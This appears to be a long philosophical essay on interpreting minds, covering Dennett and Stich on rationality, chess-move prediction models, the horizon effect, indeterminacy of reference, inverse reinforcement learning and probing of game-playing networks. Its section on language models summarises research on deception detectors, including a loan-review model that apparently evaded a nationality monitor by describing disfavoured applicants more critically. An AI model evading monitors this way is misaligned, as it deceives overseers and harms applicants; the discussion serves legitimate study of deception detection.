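If the interpreter predicts the most rational move, she will be wrong about any player who makes mistakes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published some thirty years earlier, argues that this problem is devastating for Dennett. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. People fall short of both standards, and ordinary talk about belief can easily describe their failures. An astronaut who can see an asteroid through the window may forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. A man with a severe allergy to chocolate may buy a bar and eat it.

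Stich also thinks Dennett is wrong about what people do when a prediction fails. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

He finds two answers in Dennett's writings. On one, the "hard line," the ideal stands, and we cannot coherently describe lapses from it in terms of belief and desire. In the 1971 paper, Dennett compares a theory of belief that permits a fixed amount of error to an "Official Tolerance Rule" in chess, which would count a game as legal if it had no more than a certain number of illegal moves. If weak players averaged three undetected illegal moves a game, nobody would say that the rules of their game allowed three. Dennett says that to predict what such players do, one should talk about their tendencies to push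 pieces of wood around rather than about chess moves.

The example supports only part of what Dennett needs. It shows that even frequent mistakes still count as mistakes, because they don't change the standard. But a spectator can say that a beginner wrongly believes she may castle out of check, and can predict from this that she will try it. He needs the rules of chess to describe her mistake, but he uses her false belief to predict it. Stich makes the same reply about a man who miscalculates his bank balance. Only an *ideally* rational agent would be incapable of this mistake, and we can coherently describe a man who makes it.

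The "soft line" starts with the ideal and adds specific weaknesses, such as a poor memory or a limited ability to reason. Dennett sometimes comes close to this. He agrees that people learn one another's failings by experience, but insists that this knowledge is "laid over" a framework of rationality. One of his examples is the prediction that a chess opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He calls such predictions loose generalisations, and thinks that making them rigorous would mean using the design stance or the physical stance.

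Stich prefers the soft line but would remove the ideal. In his view, people judge others by comparison with themselves, so familiar mistakes are easy to describe and only bizarre ones are a problem. He contrasts two employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt a dangerous operation because a mathematician had not yet proved the theorem that would have revealed the danger. Otto saw a red light that he knew meant he should evacuate the building, but he didn't give the order, and he says it just never occurred to him. We can easily say what Oscar believed, but Otto's failure makes us look for a hidden motive. A chess player who misses a ten-move combination is like Oscar. A player who sees that her queen is under attack, wants to save it and has a safe square available, but doesn't think of moving it, is like Otto.

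He also rejects the appeal to natural selection, which favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of it is harmless.

### Predicting human moves

Chess provides a way to measure part of what Dennett and Stich disagree about. A strong engine plays something close to the most rational move. A model trained on human games learns what people of a given strength tend to play, including their mistakes. If ideal rationality is a good guide to how people play, the engine's moves should often match theirs.

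The standard measure is how often a model's first choice is the move the human played. Random guessing would score about 3 per cent. The first Maia models, released in 2020, learned from games on the website Lichess, with a separate network for each range of player ratings. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia matches more than half of human moves, a higher share than other chess engines match.

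Newer models do better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3 and compares it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could memorise, and positions after either player runs short of time.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search (2025) | 55.9% |
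| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Original Maia (2020), using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |

The comparison includes no strong engine, so the evidence that engines are worse at predicting human moves comes from the older work. Two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and no single guess can match both, so a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that the model is wrong about how people play the rest of the time.

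Assuming that the very best players are rational does improve predictions of their moves. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, takes the sixteen moves that a version of Maia-3 ranks as most likely, scores them with the engine Stockfish, and trains a small model to re-rank them using those scores. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the proportion of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The benefit was clearest when Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. For players rated 2800 to 2900, a version that also used a profile of each player gained only 1.5 percentage points. Most games below 2800 had no engine scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about weaker players.

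Carlson also had to make sure that the players were human, so he removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts had supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the data above a rating of 3000. If he had left them in, he would have been using engine scores to predict other engines.

On this evidence, a good interpreter should expect near-perfect play only from players who are close to perfect, and should learn the typical mistakes of everyone else. That favours something like the soft line. Some of these mistakes have a recognisable pattern. *Modeling the Centaur* compared Maia with the strong engine Leela and found that Maia had a relative preference for captures and checks, as human players do, but did not share their supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards.

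Earlier moves also help predict the next one. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions to the current one improved their model's predictions substantially, but that giving it 31 brought no significant further improvement. *Otter* (2026) reports 47.6 per cent accuracy from the position alone and 55.2 per cent for a full model that also uses the history of the game and the players' time. The interpreter would expect these gains if players carry plans from one move to the next. But they are weaker evidence for plans than they look, because recent moves and time also reveal other things, such as whether the player is in a hurry.

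Learning about an individual has helped less in some studies. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on a player's own games improved Maia-2's average accuracy at matching moves by only half a percentage point. The paper treats this as a sign that move matching is a poor measure of a player's style.

None of these models needs an explicit list of beliefs and goals. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes Maia as predicting moves without searching ahead or explicitly modelling how people think. An interpreter who says "she wants to trade queens because she is a pawn up" may well predict fewer moves correctly than Maia. But the interpreter can also use that attribution to predict what the player will say afterwards, whether she will accept a draw, and what she will do if the queens stay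 on the board.

### The horizon effect

Chess programs make some mistakes that hardly any human player would. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Hans Berliner called one of them the *horizon effect*. A program that searches a fixed number of plies ahead does not evaluate what happens later, so it can rate a move that only postpones a loss as if the move prevented it.

In a simplified case, a program plays Black, looks four plies ahead and counts material, with three points for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Its bishop is trapped. White needs one move to bring the king next to the bishop and another to take it. Black also has two pawns that could each advance to attack a white knight, but White can capture the pawns.

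| Ply | If Black makes a useful move elsewhere | If Black attacks the knight with a pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black improves its position | The pawn attacks the knight |
| 2 | White's king approaches the bishop | White takes the pawn |
| 3 | Black improves its position again | Black improves its position |
| 4 | White takes the bishop | White's king approaches the bishop |
| Count | Three points lost | One point lost |

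The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped and the calculation gives the same result, so the program gives up the second pawn. It then loses the bishop, for a total loss of five points when it could have lost three.

An interpreter who assumes rationality will expect Black to give up the bishop and use the spare moves for something better. After the first pawn advances, she may conclude that the program wants to drive the knight away. An interpreter who knows the program's design expects both pawn moves. She also expects them to stop if White frees the bishop, because giving up a pawn would then lose a point and save nothing. She can predict that a program that searched eight plies ahead would keep its pawns, since its search would show that the bishop is lost even after both sacrifices.

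An interpreter taking the intentional stance can describe the mistake once somebody has explained it. She can say that the program wants to save its bishop and believes each time that the pawn move will do so. But a rational player would have learned from losing the first pawn. To predict that the program will repeat the mistake, she has to say that it believes whatever a four-ply search finds, and she could only have learned this rule from the program or from a careful study of its errors. In this case, Dennett seems to be right that making a prediction of error rigorous leads to the design stance.

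Programmers have since reduced the effect by extending the search when captures or checks are still pending. An interpreter who knew only that programs had become stronger could not have predicted which of their old mistakes would disappear.

### Language models

A chess program has the same goal in every game, and the position determines most of what it needs to know. Anything this stable is much harder to find in a language model. GPT-3.5 matched 53.7 per cent of human moves in the comparison above, slightly more than Maia-2, but this doesn't mean it was trying to win. A model that is good at continuing game records should continue a game between two beginners with a beginner's moves. An interpreter who saw only that game might conclude that the model doesn't know basic tactics, then find that it plays much better when continuing a game between grandmasters.

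*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a practical case of this problem. Developers would like a method that detects when an AI system is strategically deceiving someone, meaning that it tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test such a method, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants. The paper argues that developers don't yet have enough such examples, because attributing beliefs and intentions to current models is difficult at best, and the facts may not determine which attributions are right.

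It can be difficult to tell a plan from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. The paper applies the same test to a model that reviewed loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or a reflex that training happened to reward, and either would explain the model's good results. To tell which it is, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly,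 much as an interpreter can move White's pawn back a square to see whether the machine still moves its queen.

Role-play makes the test harder to interpret. Many experiments elicit deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether such a model intends to mislead anyone or is following an instruction to play a deceitful character. The goal an interpreter attributes to the model may therefore belong to the character and disappear when the prompt changes.

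Beliefs raise a similar problem. The paper reports that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that says opposite things in two conversations might be honest in both rather than lying in one. An interpreter knows that a chess player's beliefs should change when a piece moves, but she often cannot tell whether a sentence in a prompt has given a language model new information or a role to play.

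She could try to include the context in her scheme, as the rule for "K4" in the old chess notation includes the side to move. Her rule might be, for example, that the model believes whatever its assigned character would believe. If she states this rule before she sees the next prompt, the model's replies can refute it. But such a rule describes only one character at a time. To find out whether the model has beliefs of its own, she would need to identify something that stays the same when the character changes, and then predict how it will affect the answers of a character she has not yet tried.

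## Rival schemes that fit equally well

Some wrong tables fit a long record only because the case that would expose the error has not come up yet. For example, a move to a3 will show whether an interpreter has swapped the labels for a3 and h3. Other rivals match the favoured scheme on every mark the machine could print. To rule these out, the interpreter needs another kind of evidence, and sometimes there may be none.

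### Two games with one structure

Suppose a machine prints "D2 D3 D4". One observer reads this as a jump in peg solitaire, from hole D2 over D3 into D4. Another reads it as a switch of three dominoes in the matching domino puzzle. The positions in the two games correspond one to one, and so do the legal moves between them, so a longer printout would also fit both readings. Haugeland calls two such games *formally equivalent*.

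An interpreter can build a similar rival for chess. The mirror-image table failed at the eleventh ply of the Ruy Lopez because it kept the ordinary starting position. If she also mirrors the rules, the kings start on the d-file and the queens on the e-file. White's castling then becomes "king d1 to b1", with the rook jumping from a1 to c1, and "c1 to d1" is a legal rook move. This reading stays legal for as long as the original does. She can also rename the pieces, for example by calling the bishops archers.

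She has probably not found a different interpretation. An archer that moves like a bishop is a bishop under another name, and most players would say that two people using the mirrored board are playing chess.

Rival schemes that change the subject matter are a more serious problem. In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a chess program and a simulation of the Six-Day War of 1967 that, by an unlikely accident, compile to identical machine code. The machine would go through the same states whichever program it was running, so nothing in those states could make them about chess rather than the war.

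An interpreter could deliberately read a chess program as describing the 1967 war by translating knights as armoured brigades and squares as sectors of the Sinai. But the brigades would then advance in L-shaped jumps, which the real ones did not do. If the scheme is supposed to describe the actual war, its readings are false. It can fit as well as the chess scheme only if the war is imaginary, or if the program's states correspond to what happened in 1967.

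### Permuted reference

A rival scheme can also keep the subject matter but change which word refers to which thing. Hilary Putnam gave a general method for this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), and *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates a simplified version with three words and five individuals. For a smaller example, suppose a machine comments in English on White's king, White's queen and Black's knight, and the knight is attacking the queen.

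1. Start with the ordinary reading. Each name refers to the piece one would expect, "is white" applies to the king and the queen, and "attacks" applies to the knight and the queen, in that order.
2. Choose a permutation, which is a rule that sends each object to exactly one object and never sends two to the same one. This example sends the king to the queen, the queen to the knight and the knight to the king.
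3. Give each name a new referent by applying the rule to its old one.
4. Change what each predicate applies to by the same rule.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the king" | the king | the queen |
| "the queen" | the queen | the knight |
| "the knight" | the knight | the king |
| "is white" | the king, the queen | the queen, the knight |
| "attacks" | the knight, then the queen | the king, then the knight |

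"The knight attacks the queen" is still true on the new reading, where "the knight" refers to the king, "the queen" refers to the knight, and "attacks" applies to that pair. "The knight is white" is false on both readings. Words such as "not", "and" and "every" keep their meanings, so longer sentences also have the same truth value on both readings.

The new reading of "attacks" also works in other positions. In the new sense, one piece "attacks" another when the piece that the rule sends to the first attacks, in the ordinary sense, the piece that it sends to the second. If the knight moves and attacks the king, the new sense applies to the king and the queen, so "The knight attacks the king" is true on both readings. An interpreter could therefore publish the permuted scheme before the game and never have to revise it. Three objects allow six permutations, one of which changes nothing, so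 the ordinary reading has five rivals. The 32 pieces of a full set allow about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ permutations.

Putnam's own example reinterprets the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that, in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He offered the result as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, as PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, and did not conclude that nobody can talk about cats. Metaphysical realists hold that even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, could be false. Putnam thought they could not explain what prevents such a theory from being true under some permuted or otherwise altered reading.

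### Gavagai

W. V. Quine had raised a similar doubt about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so a speaker whose word meant one of these would say it on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage in its life.

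The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker agrees, "rabbit part" looks wrong. But the linguist had to use a foreign expression for "is the same as", and that expression might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can keep it by translating the expression that way throughout the language.

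Quine later stressed that this example concerns only what the word refers to, since all three translations make the one-word sentence true on the same occasions. His main thesis, the *indeterminacy of translation*, is stronger. He held that two linguists could write manuals that each fit everything the speakers say or are disposed to say, yet give some sentence English translations that are not even loosely equivalent. He added that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

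### Can a long text have two solutions?

Dennett agrees with Quine that two schemes could in principle fit equally well, with nothing to decide between them, but he has argued that this almost never happens in practice. He compares the problem to code-breaking. A code-breaker who finds a key that turns a long message into sense stops looking, because a second key is very unlikely to turn it into different sense. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he constructed a small crossword with two complete solutions. Such puzzles are hard to make and get harder as the grid grows.

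Dennett (1990) gives a shorter example in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*. A man scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" and falls into a coma. In English, the note is peculiar but readable. In French, it means "Large legacy—sixteen bears!", and the man had just learned that his rich uncle had left him sixteen dancing bears instead of a fortune. The note is only eighteen letters long, and nobody could expect a full page to be readable in both languages.

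Shannon's unicity distance supports Dennett's argument as long as the rivals are unrelated keys, each of which could fit every new letter only by chance. An interpreter constructs Putnam's rivals from the ordinary reading and compensates for each change with another, so they fit a library as well as a sentence. The same is true of "rabbit part", provided the linguist can adjust the rest of the grammar to match. Dennett's argument therefore shows that nobody is likely to find a second good scheme by chance, but it gives no reason to think that one can't be derived from the first.

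Quine's stronger thesis is harder to assess because he never produced two complete manuals for a real language that disagreed in the way he described. The permutation argument doesn't supply them either, because permuted readings agree about which sentences are true and differ only in what the sentences are about.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, takes a position between the two. He writes that "There is some indeterminacy and there could be lots of it", but says he doesn't know or even suspect how much there is. He agrees with Dennett that if no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another, it is wrong to say that one must be right and we just can't find out which. But he rejects Quine's claim that every language must be highly indeterminate. He thinks these views are consistent because the parts of a sentence have their own meanings,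 while a thought may not have such parts, so linguistic meaning can be fairly definite even if the thoughts behind it are not.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis also distinguishes moderate from radical indeterminacy. He considers a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. If two men fit the description about equally well, the name refers equally to both. Lewis thinks nobody should deny moderate cases like this, in which the rivals have much in common. He finds radical indeterminacy, on which "Jack the Ripper" might as well refer to a cherry, incredible.

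### A player who wants to lose

Rival schemes can also explain the same behavior by pairing different goals with different beliefs. Suppose one spectator says that a chess player wants to win and plays fairly well, while another says that she wants to lose but is badly wrong about how to do it. Both can account for her bad moves, which the first spectator calls mistakes and the second calls rare successes.

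Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, the use of computers to infer what people want from what they do. They divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function* $R$ gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each situation. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$.

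They then assume that the observer already knows the system's whole policy, so she can learn nothing more by watching its behavior. Even so, any reward function fits any policy $\pi$, because we can always pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ regardless.

That planner looks like a cheat, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. The reversed player shows why this doesn't work. Suppose White's queen has just captured the machine's queen, and the machine values each move by the material balance it expects afterwards, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook:

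| Move | Value if it wants to win | Value if it wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recapture the queen | 0 | 0 |
| Develop a bishop | −9 | +9 |
| Leave a rook undefended too | −14 | +14 |

A machine that wants to win and picks the highest value will recapture. A machine that wants to lose ought to give up the rook as well. But suppose its planner changes the sign of every value before picking the highest, as it might if it believed that the side with more material usually loses. It will then recapture too. In general, if $-p$ is the planner that reverses whatever reward it receives and then does what $p$ would do,

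$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

The two machines make the same move in every position. The second takes hardly any longer to describe, since it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They give three further pairs that fit any policy:

- an agent that wants nothing and acts this way regardless;
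- an agent whose only goal is to do exactly what it does;
- an agent whose only goal is to avoid doing what it does, and which always picks the action it values least.

All three pairs are close to the simplest possible. Any pair determines the policy, so a program that generates the pair needs only a small addition to generate the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy, and these three are only slightly more complex than it.

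The result depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to give any chosen explanation a one-letter name. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Counting running time as well as length does not change the outcome. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three listed pairs, but they expect that other strange pairs could split the complexity in any required proportion.

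They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is *more* complicated than the strange ones. Their argument rests on the details of human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need to include such facts, along with many decisions about what counts as a bias, on which people and cultures disagree.

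The conjecture is less convincing for a chess program. "It searches four plies ahead and tries to win material" may be about as short as any description of the program's policy, so simplicity does not count against the ordinary reading, although it does not rule out the reversed one.

A computer that acted on the wrong reward could do serious damage. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whichever reward it infers in this way, the loss from acting on that reward could be at least half the worst possible loss.

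Later work has identified rewards by assuming more about the planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in "Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning", study agents that choose somewhat randomly but favor better actions. An observer who sees such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to an added constant. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the observer is assumed to know how the agent plans, which rules out a reversed planner.

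### Possible tie-breakers

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to choose between such rivals. The table gives a rough assessment of each:

| Tie-breaker | Same structure | Permuted reference | "Gavagai" | Reversed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal links to the world | Usually works | Works, though Putnam objects | Excludes only distant rivals | Doesn't work |
| Conduct outside the game | Works if it involves the pieces or the war | Doesn't work | Doesn't work, if Quine is right | Works only with an assumption about error |
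| Simplicity | Doesn't work | Depends on the language | Depends on the language | Doesn't work |
| Natural properties | Doesn't work | Works, if there are any | Helps a little | Excludes some strange goals |
| Design or history | Often works | Doesn't work alone | Doesn't work alone | Helps for machines |

A robot arm that lifts pegs out of holes shows that the machine is playing solitaire rather than the domino puzzle. A camera could similarly help show what a word refers to. If the machine prints "knight" because the camera has picked up a knight, the word is causally connected to knights in a way that it isn't to kings. But Haugeland's requirement that reports should match their surroundings doesn't settle whether a report is about a rabbit or its parts, because light from the rabbit comes from its parts. The requirement also doesn't help with the two players, because they see the same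 board.

Putnam objects that an appeal to causes is "just more theory". The claim that words refer to what causes their use is itself made of words, so an interpreter can permute "causes" along with the rest, and the claim will come out true on the permuted reading. Lewis replies that the interpretation itself has to conform to the causal constraint, and that it isn't enough for the sentence about causes to come out true. He admits that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of this reply refer to, and that under the usual rules of debate the sceptic will never lose. But a person can be right without being able to win the argument. This seems correct in the case of the camera, whose connection to the knight does not depend on what anybody means by "causes".

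Lewis nevertheless did not rely on causal links. He thought they often determine reference but sometimes don't, and he preferred to account for causes through the descriptions speakers associate with their words. Those descriptions are themselves more theory, so he needed a different constraint.

Lewis adapted a constraint on interpretation from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most collections of things are a jumble, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if its words refer to the more natural collections. Merrill treated naturalness as all or nothing, but Lewis treated it as a matter of degree, so silver things are a better candidate than metal things, and metal things are better than green things. He even allowed reference to an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, since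 he had just referred to it by describing it.

Preferring natural properties counts against most permuted readings, whose predicates apply to things that have little in common apart from the permutation. It may also favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. But it requires an objective ranking of properties, which Putnam's realist opponents accept and many others do not. It also doesn't help with structural rivals, because bishops and brigades are both categories that people invented. Among goals, it counts against "to do exactly what it does", which is a jumble, but not against losing a game, which is as natural an aim as winning one.

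Simplicity favours the ordinary reading over the permuted scheme only if some words are a better starting point than others. Someone who states the permuted scheme in English must spell out the permutation, which takes up to 118 bits for 32 pieces. But a speaker whose basic words already had the permuted meanings would need the same number of bits to state the ordinary scheme. Lewis's natural properties were meant to provide a reason for preferring one starting point to the other.

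Many rival interpretations that seem to fit equally well can be told apart by observing more of the system's behavior. Bennett discusses an animal that snaps at small dark things, usually flies but occasionally bits of bark. It may believe each time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it may believe that it is getting something small and dark, and never be wrong. If the animal also catches flies in other ways but ignores every other chance to eat bark, the first reading is better. If it had no other dealings with flies, Bennett would be willing to leave the matter undecided.

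We can try the same test on the two chess players. Someone who wants to lose can resign, so a player who never resigns from a good position probably doesn't want to lose. But the second spectator can answer that the player is also wrong about resigning, and about everything else that would help her lose. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes all of this conduct, so none of it can prove him wrong.

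The natural reply, that nobody is wrong in such a convenient way, relies on a principle of charity that the spectator has assumed, not learned from the player's conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles *normative assumptions*. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The reversed player is therefore a poor reason to doubt ordinary judgments about chess players, but a good one to ask which assumptions an interpreter is making, especially about a machine whose errors might not resemble human ones.

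**Design and history.** If a programmer's notes describe a chess program, most people will accept that the machine is playing chess rather than fighting an imaginary war. The notes can also show whether the programmer told it to maximise its score or to minimise it. Dennett warns against treating such evidence as final, because an inventor is only one more user of the invention. Someone who tries to build an alarm clock may produce something that works only as a paperweight. Historians have no such notes for the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. They take it to be a model of the heavens because the periods of its wheels would have made it a good one.

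Dennett also uses the example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa, but years after its owners move it to Panama, it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks the owners' wishes determine which coin it is a mistake to accept, and that natural selection plays a similar role for animals. Bennett objects that a vending machine is too simple to have beliefs, so it doesn't matter if we can't say when it is wrong. He thinks an observer can identify a more complex creature's errors from how it deals with its surroundings, without knowing how it came to exist. People did so for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection.

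Designers' notes are also texts, and Putnam's and Quine's rivals apply to them as much as to the machine's printout.

### Looking for the answer inside

An observer might hope to settle the matter by examining the system's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand that only four tens could beat, and her opponent Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may call because she wants his money and is judging by the cards, which make four tens unlikely. Or she may call because she is in love with him, wants him to win, and is judging by his confidence. Watching her play another hand in which she knew his cards would help to distinguish these explanations, and so would examining her algorithm. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call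 if the chance is below one half.

The algorithm helps only if a variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that chance. Programmers choose the labels in a program, but the brain has no such labels. Dennett makes the same point with a call he made while umpiring a baseball game. He jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "Safe!", and afterwards he didn't know which he had meant. A brain scan might have found a representation of each decision in the appropriate place. Someone would then have had to work out what those representations meant, and which of them, if either, was his decision.

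## Testing schemes for the inner states of game-playing networks

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalled hearing a chess program's designer criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the habit was a by-product of its other calculations.

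Suppose the program adds points to a position's score for every square its pieces attack. A queen on its starting square attacks very few squares, so moves that bring it out score well. An observer who reads this rule can predict when the program won't bring its queen out. The queen should stay where it is if bringing it out adds no attacked squares, and the habit should disappear if a programmer deletes the bonus. But the observer would be wrong to reject the designer's remark merely because she found no sentence about queens, since the remark still predicts the moves.

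Fodor held that real beliefs need inner representations. On his view, to believe that the queen is under attack is to have an inner token that means this and plays the right part in reasoning and action, such as causing the player to move her queen. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he answered Dennett's example by separating a program from its data. He argued that a machine can follow a rule that is written nowhere inside it, but must represent the information to which it applies the rule. The rival program could therefore have had its habit without a token for it, but it still needed tokens for where the pieces stood.

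An investigator can look for such tokens. In an ordinary chess program, the programmer's notes identify the part of memory that holds the contents of the square e4. A neural network has no such notes, because the training process sets its millions of internal numbers automatically.

### Reading a network with a probe

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that predicts a specified feature of the position from these numbers, such as what is on e4. Researchers train it on activations from many positions, paired with the right answers, and then test it on new positions. A probe is therefore an interpretation scheme for inner states. Its tokens are lists of activations, and its fit is the share of squares it predicts correctly.

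The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer, it multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. With 512 activations, 64 squares and three possible states per square, it has 98,304 weights. A more flexible probe is itself a small neural network and can combine activations in more complicated ways.

This flexibility makes gratuitous success possible. If the activations preserve the complete list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game and compute the board from that list. Its readings would be right on new positions too, but the network would have supplied only the list. The prime-testing device with an input record had the same fault, since its interpreter had to do the calculation.

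Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model whose activations let probes identify parts of speech with high accuracy. For comparison they made up a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag from the usual 45 and keeps it wherever the word appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

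| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged only on the real tags. The results on the random tags show that the large probe could have scored nearly as well with little help from the grammatical information in ELMo's representations, though they don't prove that it did. The large probe tended to wrongly label "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it had combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve their selectivity.

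The choice of control is also disputed. In a control task, a word like "love" always has the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the comparison may be of little use for tasks that depend on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes judging a probe by the length of the description needed to convey the correct labels with its help, counting the effort of learning the probe. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. A probe that memorises half the vocabulary would shorten the total description very little, because its own description would be so long.

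### Othello and the side to move

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then turn over, and a move that traps nothing is illegal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next move from the list of earlier ones. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked move was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate stayed nearly as low when the researchers left every game beginning with one of the four possible first moves out of the training data.

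They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than a fifth of the squares. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent, but the same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when trained on a network with random weights. The probe with a hidden layer was evidently not working out the board from just any record of the moves, but it may have been doing part of the computation.

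Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough once they changed the labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the side about to move ("mine") or to its opponent ("theirs"), and accuracy rose above 99 per cent in the later layers. The two sets of labels are related as follows:

| Disc | Side to move | By colour | By owner |
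|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | black | mine |
| Black | White | black | theirs |
| White | Black | white | theirs |
| White | White | white | mine |

Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then $m \times t$, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but cannot multiply them, so if the network stores $m$, the probe can identify colour only at chance level. It can still detect empty squares, which make up roughly half the board on average over a game. It would misclassify about half of the remaining squares, or about a quarter of all squares, which is slightly more than the error rate of Li and colleagues' linear probes.

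The change to the scheme is a general rule, like the one in old chess notation by which "K4" names a different square for each player, though changing a scheme after it fails can sometimes be a way of patching it. The change also allowed a much less flexible probe to recover the board. Storing the board in this form would plausibly suit the network, because the rules for trapping discs are the same for both players once their colours are exchanged.

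### Changing the board from inside

A probe can succeed by reading information that the network stores but never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene on the activations. Li and colleagues' test went roughly like this:

1. Run the network on the start of a game and choose one square, say a black disc on c3.
2. Adjust the activations until the probe reads the square as white, leaving the list of moves unchanged.
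3. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation.
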